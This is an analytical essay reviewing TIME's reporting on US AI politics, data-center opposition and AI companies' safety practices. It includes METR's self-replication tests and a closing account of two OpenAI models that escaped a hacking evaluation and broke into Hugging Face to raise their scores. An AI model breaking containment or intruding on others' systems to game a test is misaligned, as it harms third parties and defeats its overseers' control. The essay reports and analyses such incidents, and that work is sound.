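For the vote to be so lopsided, Republicans had to turn against a provision their own party had written. Transformer's *How MAGA learned to love AI safety* describes how they did. Marjorie Taylor Greene, then a congresswoman from Georgia, said she had not known the ban was in the bill and would have voted no. Angela Paxton, a Texas state senator, wrote an open letter asking the Senate to remove it. She favoured light regulation but wanted states to be able to protect children. Both women were concerned mainly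 with states' rights and families, so they were unlikely but useful allies for people worried about superhuman AI.

Supporters of preemption tried again later in the year, but by December, as Quartz noted, the ban had failed twice in five months. Technology companies including Meta, Alphabet, Microsoft and OpenAI had spent $50 million on federal lobbying in nine months. Trump then signed an executive order against state AI laws. Straight Arrow News' *Conservative group pushes Trump to ditch Big Tech over AI concerns* describes the order as blocking state regulation, which overstates its effect. A president can direct the Justice Department to sue states and can threaten their federal grants, as this order did, but cannot repeal their laws.

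In June 2026, states were still passing protections for children who use AI, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026). That September, Senate negotiators were still trying to write preemption into law. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a draft that would override state AI laws, but would also impose a legal duty of care on AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models. The 2025 ban had offered states nothing similar in return. Preemption was still a proposal, but a more serious one than the version the Senate had rejected.

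### Keeping minors off chatbots

Pillay wrote about the GUARD Act, a narrower bill that could more fairly be called bipartisan. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator from Missouri, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat from Connecticut, introduced it in October 2025. The bill would keep minors off AI chatbots and make companies check users' ages. Hawley had also opposed preemption, and told Quartz that AI companies were "replaying what they did with social media".

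Such a ban would require companies to check every user's age, which puts adults' privacy at risk. It would also take chatbots away from teenagers who use them for homework, along with those who use them as companions. Supporters answer that some children have already been seriously harmed and that parents cannot supervise every conversation.

The bill had not become law by June 2026, and states were still filling the gap left by Congress. On 5 August the Senate Commerce Committee unanimously passed a children's online safety package that takes a milder approach to chatbots. It would require AI companies to add privacy safeguards and "family accounts" that let parents manage a child's use. Birnbaum (2026) reported in *Meta, Google Online Child Safety Rules Advance in US Senate* that the House had passed a weaker version in June, and that the chambers disagreed over whether companies should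 have a legal duty to prevent harm to minors.

### The argument inside Trump's party

In February 2026 Booth reported that the United States had declined to back the International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on AI's risks chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The report has no legal force, but the refusal fit the administration's view that warnings about AI were mostly an obstacle to winning a race with China.

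Three months later, more than 60 of Trump's most loyal supporters challenged that view in a letter asking him to have the most powerful models tested and approved before release. Axios' *60+ MAGA allies tell Trump to vet AI before release* (2026) broke the story on 18 May and named Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon and the activists Amy Kremer and Brendan Steinhauser among the signers.

Chow went further the next day. In an extract republished by the Institute for Family Studies as *Could MAGA Turn Trump Against AI?* (2026), he wrote that an AI safety movement within MAGA threatened to overtake the technology industry's allies in the White House. Besides the letter, he cited changes within the administration. David Sacks, the investor who had led Trump's AI policy, had announced in March that he was leaving that role, and the chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and the Treasury secretary, Scott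 Bessent, were reportedly pushing for guardrails.

The first evidence against the claim came within days, when Trump postponed an order he had been about to sign. The order would have created a voluntary system for testing models, which was much less than the letter's signers wanted. Fortune (2026), citing Politico, reported that Sacks had first indicated he would not oppose the order and then warned Trump that voluntary checks would work like a licence. Sacks evidently still had influence after leaving his position. Chow was right about a split in the party but too quick to suggest which side was winning. The signers' central idea reappeared in the Senate's September draft, so it had more support in Congress than the postponement suggested.

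### Data centers

Data centers gave this discontent a local target, because people have no vote on how OpenAI trains a model but can vote out a councillor who approves a data center.

Chow and Booth opened their February cover story, "The People vs. AI", at a church in Richmond, Virginia, where nearly 200 people had gathered before lobbying state legislators about electricity, water and noise. They came from farms and suburbs and from both parties. The story presented them as part of a wider public that thinks AI is moving too fast. Jacobs wrote in *The Story Behind TIME's 'The People vs. AI' Cover* that Chow also interviewed a Texas pastor, nurses, filmmakers, a contributor to Bannon's podcast, and parents whose child died by suicide after forming a relationship with a chatbot. Jacobs cited 4,000 data centers in the United States, with nearly 3,000 more on the way.

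These people have different objections. A grieving parent wants safer chatbots, while a farmer in Botetourt County may have no complaint about chatbots. Calling them one movement is reasonable if they vote and lobby together, but a law that satisfied one group could do nothing for the others.

Chow had also reported on how data centers affect the places where they are built. In February he described a housing shortage in Abilene, Texas, where construction of Stargate, a giant data center project for OpenAI, had brought in workers faster than the city could house them. In March he wrote about Henrico County, Virginia, where officials were using money from data centers to pay for affordable housing. The second story usefully balances the first by showing that a local government can benefit from the industry.

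In June Chow returned to Abilene for "Broken Bones, Lawsuits, and NDAs", his investigation into injuries among Stargate's builders. The article draws on government reports, court documents, 911 calls and interviews with workers. Workers who have signed nondisclosure agreements take a legal risk by talking, but emergency calls and court files exist whether or not anyone agrees to an interview. A 911 call establishes when an emergency happened and what kind it was but rarely its cause, which a lawsuit may explain in detail, though only from one side until a court has tested the claims.

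Such records can show that people were hurt and how, but showing that Stargate is more dangerous than other building sites of its size would also require comparing injuries per hour worked. The investigation is decent evidence against the suspicion that TIME's commercial agreement with OpenAI softens its coverage, since it reports broken bones at OpenAI's flagship project.

### From protests to elections

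A week before the Stargate investigation, Chow described in "The Growing Political Power of Anti-Data Center Activists" how activists were using elections to pressure politicians. He reported that Seattle, Holyoke in Massachusetts and Monterey Park in California had all passed bans that month. Voters in Festus, Missouri, had removed half the city council after it approved a $6 billion project. Arizona's governor signed a budget that suspended tax breaks for data centers for three years.

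He also covered a defeat in El Paso, where about 180 people spent more than eight hours urging the city council to take back tax breaks promised to Meta. The council voted 5–3 against doing so. The mayor and some members argued that breaking a binding agreement would put taxpayers at risk.

By August, candidates for national office were also under pressure. Mike Rogers, the Republican nominee for the Senate in Michigan, endorsed a one-year moratorium on construction, and The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that other Republicans were using "data center" as an insult, despite Trump's enthusiasm for the industry. Axios' *Data center uproar scrambles the midterm election* (2026) described candidates in both parties backing away from projects that their leaders had sought.

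Nix's cover story, *Ohio's Data-Center Revolt Is Upending the Midterms* (2026), appeared on 29 October, five days before the vote. Nix argued that the backlash might help Democrats in a conservative state. Other reporters found the same mix of people in Ohio. NPR's *How a lifelong Republican came to lead the data center battle* (2026) profiled Nick Owens, a small-town lawyer who had spent many hours trying to learn what a developer planned for 1,000 acres near his home. Signal Ohio named an environmentalist, an "election integrity" campaigner and an anti-vaccine lobbyist who all expected a lively turnout at the same public meeting. Unions had also joined the fight, which complicated matters for Democrats because many union members work in construction.

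### How bipartisan, and how grassroots?

Polls support the claim that opposition crosses party lines. In the Pew survey that Chow and Booth cited, five times as many Americans were concerned about AI's growing use in daily life as were excited by it, though that question was not about data centers. In a May 2026 Gallup poll, 71% of Americans said they would oppose a data center in their area, a majority too large to come from one party alone.

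The November elections provided stronger evidence. *Voters Rebuff Data Centers in Nearly Every Ballot Measure* (2026), published by Political Wire, collects reports that voters in ten states decided 41 local measures on data centers, and that only one town voted in the industry's favour. In *Data centers were on the ballot, and voters sent unmistakable message*, Betz (2026) reported for Fox Business that voters were worried about electricity bills, land use and local control. A measure usually reaches the ballot only where opponents have already organised, so these places were not a random sample, but the result is still remarkable given how much money the industry has to spend.

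The benefit to candidates was less even. Democrats won the races for senator and governor in Texas. Ruddock (2026) noted in *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* that data centers had featured in their campaigns. Senator-elect James Talarico wanted to end a sales tax exemption projected to cost nearly $3.3 billion, and Governor-elect Gina Hinojosa had called for a moratorium. In Ohio, voters elected critics of data centers, according to The Columbus Focal's *Ohio Voters Reject Data Center Expansion at the Ballot Box* (2026).

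This fits Nix's argument but does not prove that data centers won those elections. The president's party usually loses ground in midterms, and voters had many other reasons to be unhappy. The ballot measures are better evidence of opinion on data centers because people were voting on that issue alone. Together the results suggest that Republicans and Democrats share the cause, but that Democrats found it easier to campaign on because they were out of power.

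Some parts of the movement are more grassroots than others. Spitfire News reported in March that Humans First, an anti-AI group recruiting left-wing activists in New York, was quietly run by MAGA Republicans. The group was also behind the May letter to Trump. Kyrsten Sinema, a former senator who co-chairs the industry's AI Infrastructure Coalition, told Chow that a "foreign influence campaign" had scored a victory in Arizona, but she gave no evidence in her statement. Other critics suspect donors who worry about AI risk, because they do fund national advocacy. Protesters reject such charges. Tony Faber, at a demonstration in New Jersey, told The New Republic that the many volunteer groups there were "as authentic as it gets".

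Outside money is a poor explanation for the 180 speakers in El Paso or the votes of dozens of towns, because people there had obvious reasons of their own to object. It could explain a national letter or a well-run website. "Grassroots" therefore fairly describes the local campaigns but is doubtful for some of the organizations that claim to speak for them.

The industry may now also face more trouble in Washington. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Data centres lost 40 of 41 US ballot votes* that Ed Markey, a Democratic senator from Massachusetts, said after the election that technology executives would need to "plant new forests for all of the subpoenas".

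## Reporting on how AI companies handle safety

By early 2024, governments and AI companies had agreed to deal with dangerous models by testing them. Henshall (2024), in *Nobody Knows How to Safety-Test AI*, reported that the people writing the tests did not think the tests were ready. Booth wrote most of TIME's later stories on the subject, covering companies' safety grades, promises they broke or bent, and finally a test that went badly wrong.

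### What a test can prove

Henshall's story, published on 21 March 2024, centred on METR, a nonprofit that Beth Barnes founded after leaving OpenAI in 2022. METR first looked at whether a model could earn money, buy computing power and use it to run more copies of itself. It later looked more broadly at whether models could carry out complex tasks online without supervision. Barnes was especially worried about a model that could act independently, because people could not simply turn it off.

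A single success in such a test shows that a danger exists, but a failure doesn't rule it out, because the testers may simply have used the wrong prompt. To make failures more informative, METR's researchers looked for the best prompts, supplied useful tools, and gave the models extra training in the skills they would need. If a model still came nowhere near succeeding, METR was fairly confident that it would also fail after release, even if it became slightly more powerful. This reasoning works only while models fail by a wide margin, and Barnes expected METR to become less sure as models improved.

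Chris Painter, METR's policy director, said these evaluations "are not ready." An official at the US AI Safety Institute and a researcher at OpenAI admitted similar doubts, so the headline was only a slight exaggeration.

Connor Leahy, who runs the AI safety company Conjecture, was harsher. He warned that METR could be complicit in "safetywashing" by lending respectability to companies that kept building dangerous systems, and that companies could shut out any tester who criticised them. Barnes conceded much of this. She would have preferred to stop building larger models until people understood the risks, and she wanted governments to make companies give testers access. Dan Hendrycks, of the Center for AI Safety, thought testing had distracted from laws that would make companies pay for the harm they cause. Henshall told readers that Hendrycks advised Elon Musk's AI company and that Barnes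 used to work at OpenAI. He had left out this kind of disclosure when he quoted Helen Toner five months earlier.

Testers have since become much better at finding dangers, as Anthropic's warning about Fable 5 and Mythos 5 showed. Governments also do some of this testing. TIME's *Inside the U.K.'s Bold Experiment in AI Safety* (2025) described a state institute whose researchers look for dangers without the conflicts of interest they would face in industry.

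Proving that a model is safe is, if anything, harder than it was in 2024, because models' abilities are no longer far below a dangerous level. Henshall called that year's models "reassuringly bad" at surviving on their own, even with METR's help. In July 2026, two OpenAI models escaped a test and broke into another company's systems.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute publishes the AI Safety Index, which rates how careful AI developers are. Outsiders can judge this even when they cannot prove that a model is safe. TIME covered the first edition in December 2024, and Booth covered the July 2026 edition under the headline "The Latest AI Safety Rankings Are In. Nobody Gets an A".

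A panel of outside experts grades each company in six areas: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety (the company's plans for controlling AI powerful enough to threaten humanity), governance and accountability, and information sharing. The experts use public material and information from the companies, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*. Grades follow the American school scale, from 4 points for an A to 0 for an F.

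| Company | December 2024 | July 2025 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C | C+ | C+ |
| OpenAI | D+ | C | C |
| Google DeepMind | D+ | C- | C |
| Meta | F | D | Fourth place, a pass |
| Zhipu AI, now Z.ai | D | F | A pass |
| Alibaba | Not graded | Not graded | A pass |
| xAI | D- | D | F |
| DeepSeek | Not graded | F | F |
| Mistral | Not graded | Not graded | F, last place |

The top three companies improved between the first edition and the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025), but their grades have barely changed since. Meta rose from last place to fourth, while xAI fell from a poor grade to a failing one. Mistral, Europe's leading AI company, came last even though the European Union has some of the strictest AI rules.

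A company's safety grade can stay steady while its behaviour changes. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) highlighted the July finding that the largest companies had weakened important safety commitments while their models became more powerful. The reviewers also objected to military work. According to Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all gradually reversed earlier bans on it. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* cautions that this was the panel's view of a change in policy, and that military use does not by itself make a model unsafe. The grades therefore reflect both the panel's assessment of how careful companies are and its opinions about what AI should be used for.

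The method also favours companies that explain themselves. In December 2025 all five American companies except Meta answered the institute's survey, Fortune (2025) reported. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, took the response as a sign that the industry was paying attention, and credited Google with becoming more open about its whistleblower policy. Google DeepMind has complained that the index misses much of its safety work. Both may be right, because publishing a policy helps outsiders but is weak evidence that staff follow it. OpenAI had the best mark for risk assessment in the July 2026 edition, thanks to its broad set of tests and its work with outside testers, but two weeks later it disclosed that its models had escaped during a test.

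SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates how companies manage risk, also put Anthropic first and OpenAI second in 2025, but placed Meta slightly ahead of Google DeepMind. It rated none of them better than "weak". The top two places and the low marks therefore do not depend on one panel's judgment, but the order in the middle does.

The index's publisher campaigns for limits on AI, so it is not neutral. It is also one of Tarbell's donors, which TIME should disclose whenever it covers the index.

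### A pledge and a law

In August 2025 Booth reported that 60 British lawmakers had accused Google of breaking a safety pledge. Google and other companies had promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to be open about how they assessed their models' risks and to explain what part outsiders such as governments played. Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 but did not publish the model's first safety document until about three weeks later. The lawmakers objected to the delay and to the lack of detail about outside testing. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments and that outside testers had examined the model.

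The lawmakers had the stronger argument, because a safety report is most useful before the public has the model. Google did have a technical defence, since the pledge set no deadline. The pledge was also voluntary, so the lawmakers could embarrass Google but not penalise it.

California made some duties law that autumn with SB 53, and on 8 October Booth explained its protections for whistleblowers. TIME called them an "important step forward" with limits. The law bars large AI developers from punishing certain employees for warning the authorities or company managers about a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law. Developers must also provide an anonymous way to report such concerns.

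But the law protects only employees whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious incidents, which excludes contractors and most other staff. It does not cover warnings about dangers too small to count as catastrophic, or concerns taken to a reporter. When Booth wrote about OpenAI the following July, the employee who explained how the company monitored its models would speak only anonymously.

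### Three days inside Anthropic

Booth spent three days at Anthropic's San Francisco headquarters for the March 2026 cover story and interviewed nearly a dozen executives and researchers, according to his account in *Behind my first TIME cover*. He wanted to see how Anthropic was using Claude to speed up research on the next version of Claude. When a contract dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon then became a public fight, Booth and his co-author, Perrigo, started phoning defence officials and people familiar with both sides of the talks.

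The cover story, as retold by the Ukrainian site Hvylya, describes how five members of the Anthropic team that looks for dangerous abilities in its models received test results at a conference a year earlier. A controlled trial indicated that a forthcoming version of Claude could help terrorists make biological weapons. They hurried to their hotel room, tipped a bed on its side to use as a desk, and studied the results for hours without deciding whether the model was safe. Logan Graham, the team's leader, recalled it as "a fun and interesting day". Anthropic delayed the release of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by ten days.

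The anecdote flatters Anthropic by showing the company holding back a product for safety. It also illustrates the problem Henshall had described two years before, since even a proper trial left the experts unsure. Dave Orr, the head of safeguards, compared the company's position to driving along a cliff road where a mistake is fatal, and added, "Now we're driving at 75 instead of 25." His remark suggests that the company wasn't seeking only reassuring coverage.

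The dispute with the Pentagon was over how the military could use Claude. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic did not allow mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons, while the Pentagon wanted the right to use the models "for any lawful purpose". Amodei argued that the models were not reliable enough to run autonomous weapons. On surveillance, he said AI could combine harmless public data, such as location records and browsing history, into a detailed picture of any citizen's life.

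On the day the cover story appeared, TIME also published the full transcript of an interview with Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who led the negotiations. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported Michael's view that the government should decide how the military uses AI. The Inquirer's report also shows how hard the talks were to reconstruct, since a defence official and Anthropic gave starkly different accounts of a discussion about whether the military could use Claude to help shoot down a nuclear missile. Albergotti (2026), in *Pentagon's Anthropic feud deepened after tense exchange over missile attacks*, described a similar exchange in December, in which Amodei's answer outraged Michael.

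Michael made a serious argument that voters can remove a government but not the head of an AI company, and that a commander cannot depend on a tool whose supplier may object in a crisis. But that was a reason for the Pentagon to buy from another company, which it was free to do. Instead, President Trump ordered the whole federal government to stop using Anthropic's products and gave the Pentagon six months to phase them out. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also declared the company a supply-chain risk, which barred contractors from using Claude in military work. According to Booth, no American company had received that label before.

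Anthropic was less firm about its other promises. Axios' *The race to catch Claude* (2026) noted that on the day the Pentagon threatened to cut the company off, it said it would soften the central commitment of its safety framework. Anthropic said this was because one company's pledge could not last while its rivals made none.

The courts have not settled the dispute. In August 2026 a judge in California found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for what it had said about AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The dissenting judge thought the law was meant for suppliers that might sabotage a product, not for a contractor openly enforcing its own terms. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* that the company asked all the court's judges on 13 October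 to reconsider.

In practice the Pentagon has already replaced Claude. The Pentagon's chief technology officer said in September that about 90% of its classified AI work had moved to other systems. In October Shyam Sankar, an executive at the military contractor Palantir, said the replacement was complete and had caused no operational problems (Stan, 2026, *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*). Even if Anthropic wins its case, it may not get the work back.

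Access may have made TIME kinder to Anthropic. In his note on the cover, Booth thanked an Anthropic employee for "deep access", though also for "never shying away from the hard questions". Four months later he defended an Anthropic advertisement that many people found tone-deaf, arguing that it was more candid than most AI marketing. TIME's owner also runs a company that has invested in Anthropic.

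However, the reporters sought out Anthropic's opponents, and the transcript let readers judge Michael's case from his own words. Access probably affected which scenes the reporters could use more than it affected their opinions. Anthropic presents itself as the company that worries most about AI, so even an alarming story from its safety team can help its image.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

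In July 2026, Booth covered an OpenAI safety failure in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model*, which TIME also ran under the headline "What We Should Learn From AI's 'Warning Shot'". OpenAI did not respond to TIME's request for comment, and Booth (2026) relied instead on public statements, outside experts and an anonymous employee.

OpenAI had been testing how well its models could exploit weaknesses in software. Two models, the newly released GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased one, escaped the test environment and reached the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to get information that would improve their scores. Hugging Face reported the attack to the police and announced it on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. Five days later, OpenAI disclosed that its models were responsible.

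Observers told TIME that this was the first real case of people losing control of an AI system. The computer scientist Cal Newport disagreed, writing that OpenAI had set the models up to break into computers and that the real problem was the company's sloppiness. In *OpenAI's Warning Shot Taught Us Something We Should Already Know*, which introduces an opinion essay he wrote for TIME, Garrison Lovely pointed out that nobody outside the company knew how OpenAI had worded the instructions. The wording could show whether the models had taken their orders too far or had cheated in a new way.

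Newport is right about the sloppiness, but that does not rule out a loss of control. OpenAI asked the models to hack, but not to hack Hugging Face. People familiar with the investigation told Reuters that OpenAI failed to notice an attack lasting days, according to Axios' *OpenAI's Hugging Face hack is a cybersecurity warning shot* (2026).

The incident also showed that a capable model is most dangerous during thorough testing. OpenAI had turned off the models' usual safeguards against hacking to measure their full ability, much as METR gave models every advantage in 2024. This is still the right way to look for a dangerous ability.

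The experts in Booth's article therefore wanted stronger containment. Heidy Khlaaf, of the AI Now Institute, said the environment was never truly sealed, because the models could connect to a service for downloading software. She used to audit the systems of nuclear plants, whose operators often cut the physical connection to the internet. OpenAI has at least partly acted on this by introducing stricter controls on its infrastructure, which it said had slowed its research. The OpenAI employee doubted that any fix could be complete, because nobody can block everything a creative model might try. The employee said models had escaped before, and OpenAI had reported another case the day before it disclosed the attack.

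Better monitoring seems the easiest change to make. OpenAI watches its agents closely in ordinary internal use, according to the employee, but ran its evaluations on a separate system that it did not monitor by default. Zack Korman, whose company sells oversight of AI agents, called it "irresponsible" not to watch a hacking test, and his point is hard to fault despite his commercial interest. OpenAI accepted that it needed better monitoring, stronger protections during tests and better-behaved models, but these were still aims when Booth wrote.

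Some experts thought OpenAI should have gone further. They told Fortune (2026) that the models might have crossed a threshold at which the company's own policy required it to pause development. The following week, Altman was in Washington asking for a quick rollout of its latest model.

Khlaaf also wanted companies to work more on abilities that help defenders, such as detecting attacks and repairing software. Nvidia soon launched an alliance of more than 40 organisations to share open tools for that purpose. The alliance grew out of frustration that Hugging Face could not use the best American models against the intruders and had turned to Chinese ones. Platformer considered it mostly a lobbying effort for open models. That is plausible, but the complaint behind the alliance was real.

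The law did not require OpenAI to disclose any of this. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act make companies report an incident only if it risks more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage. Alex Bores, who sponsored the New York law, said the version legislators passed would have covered the attack. He blamed lobbying by OpenAI and others for the weaker version the governor signed. Booth's story does not mention TIME's deal with OpenAI, which readers might have wanted to know about.
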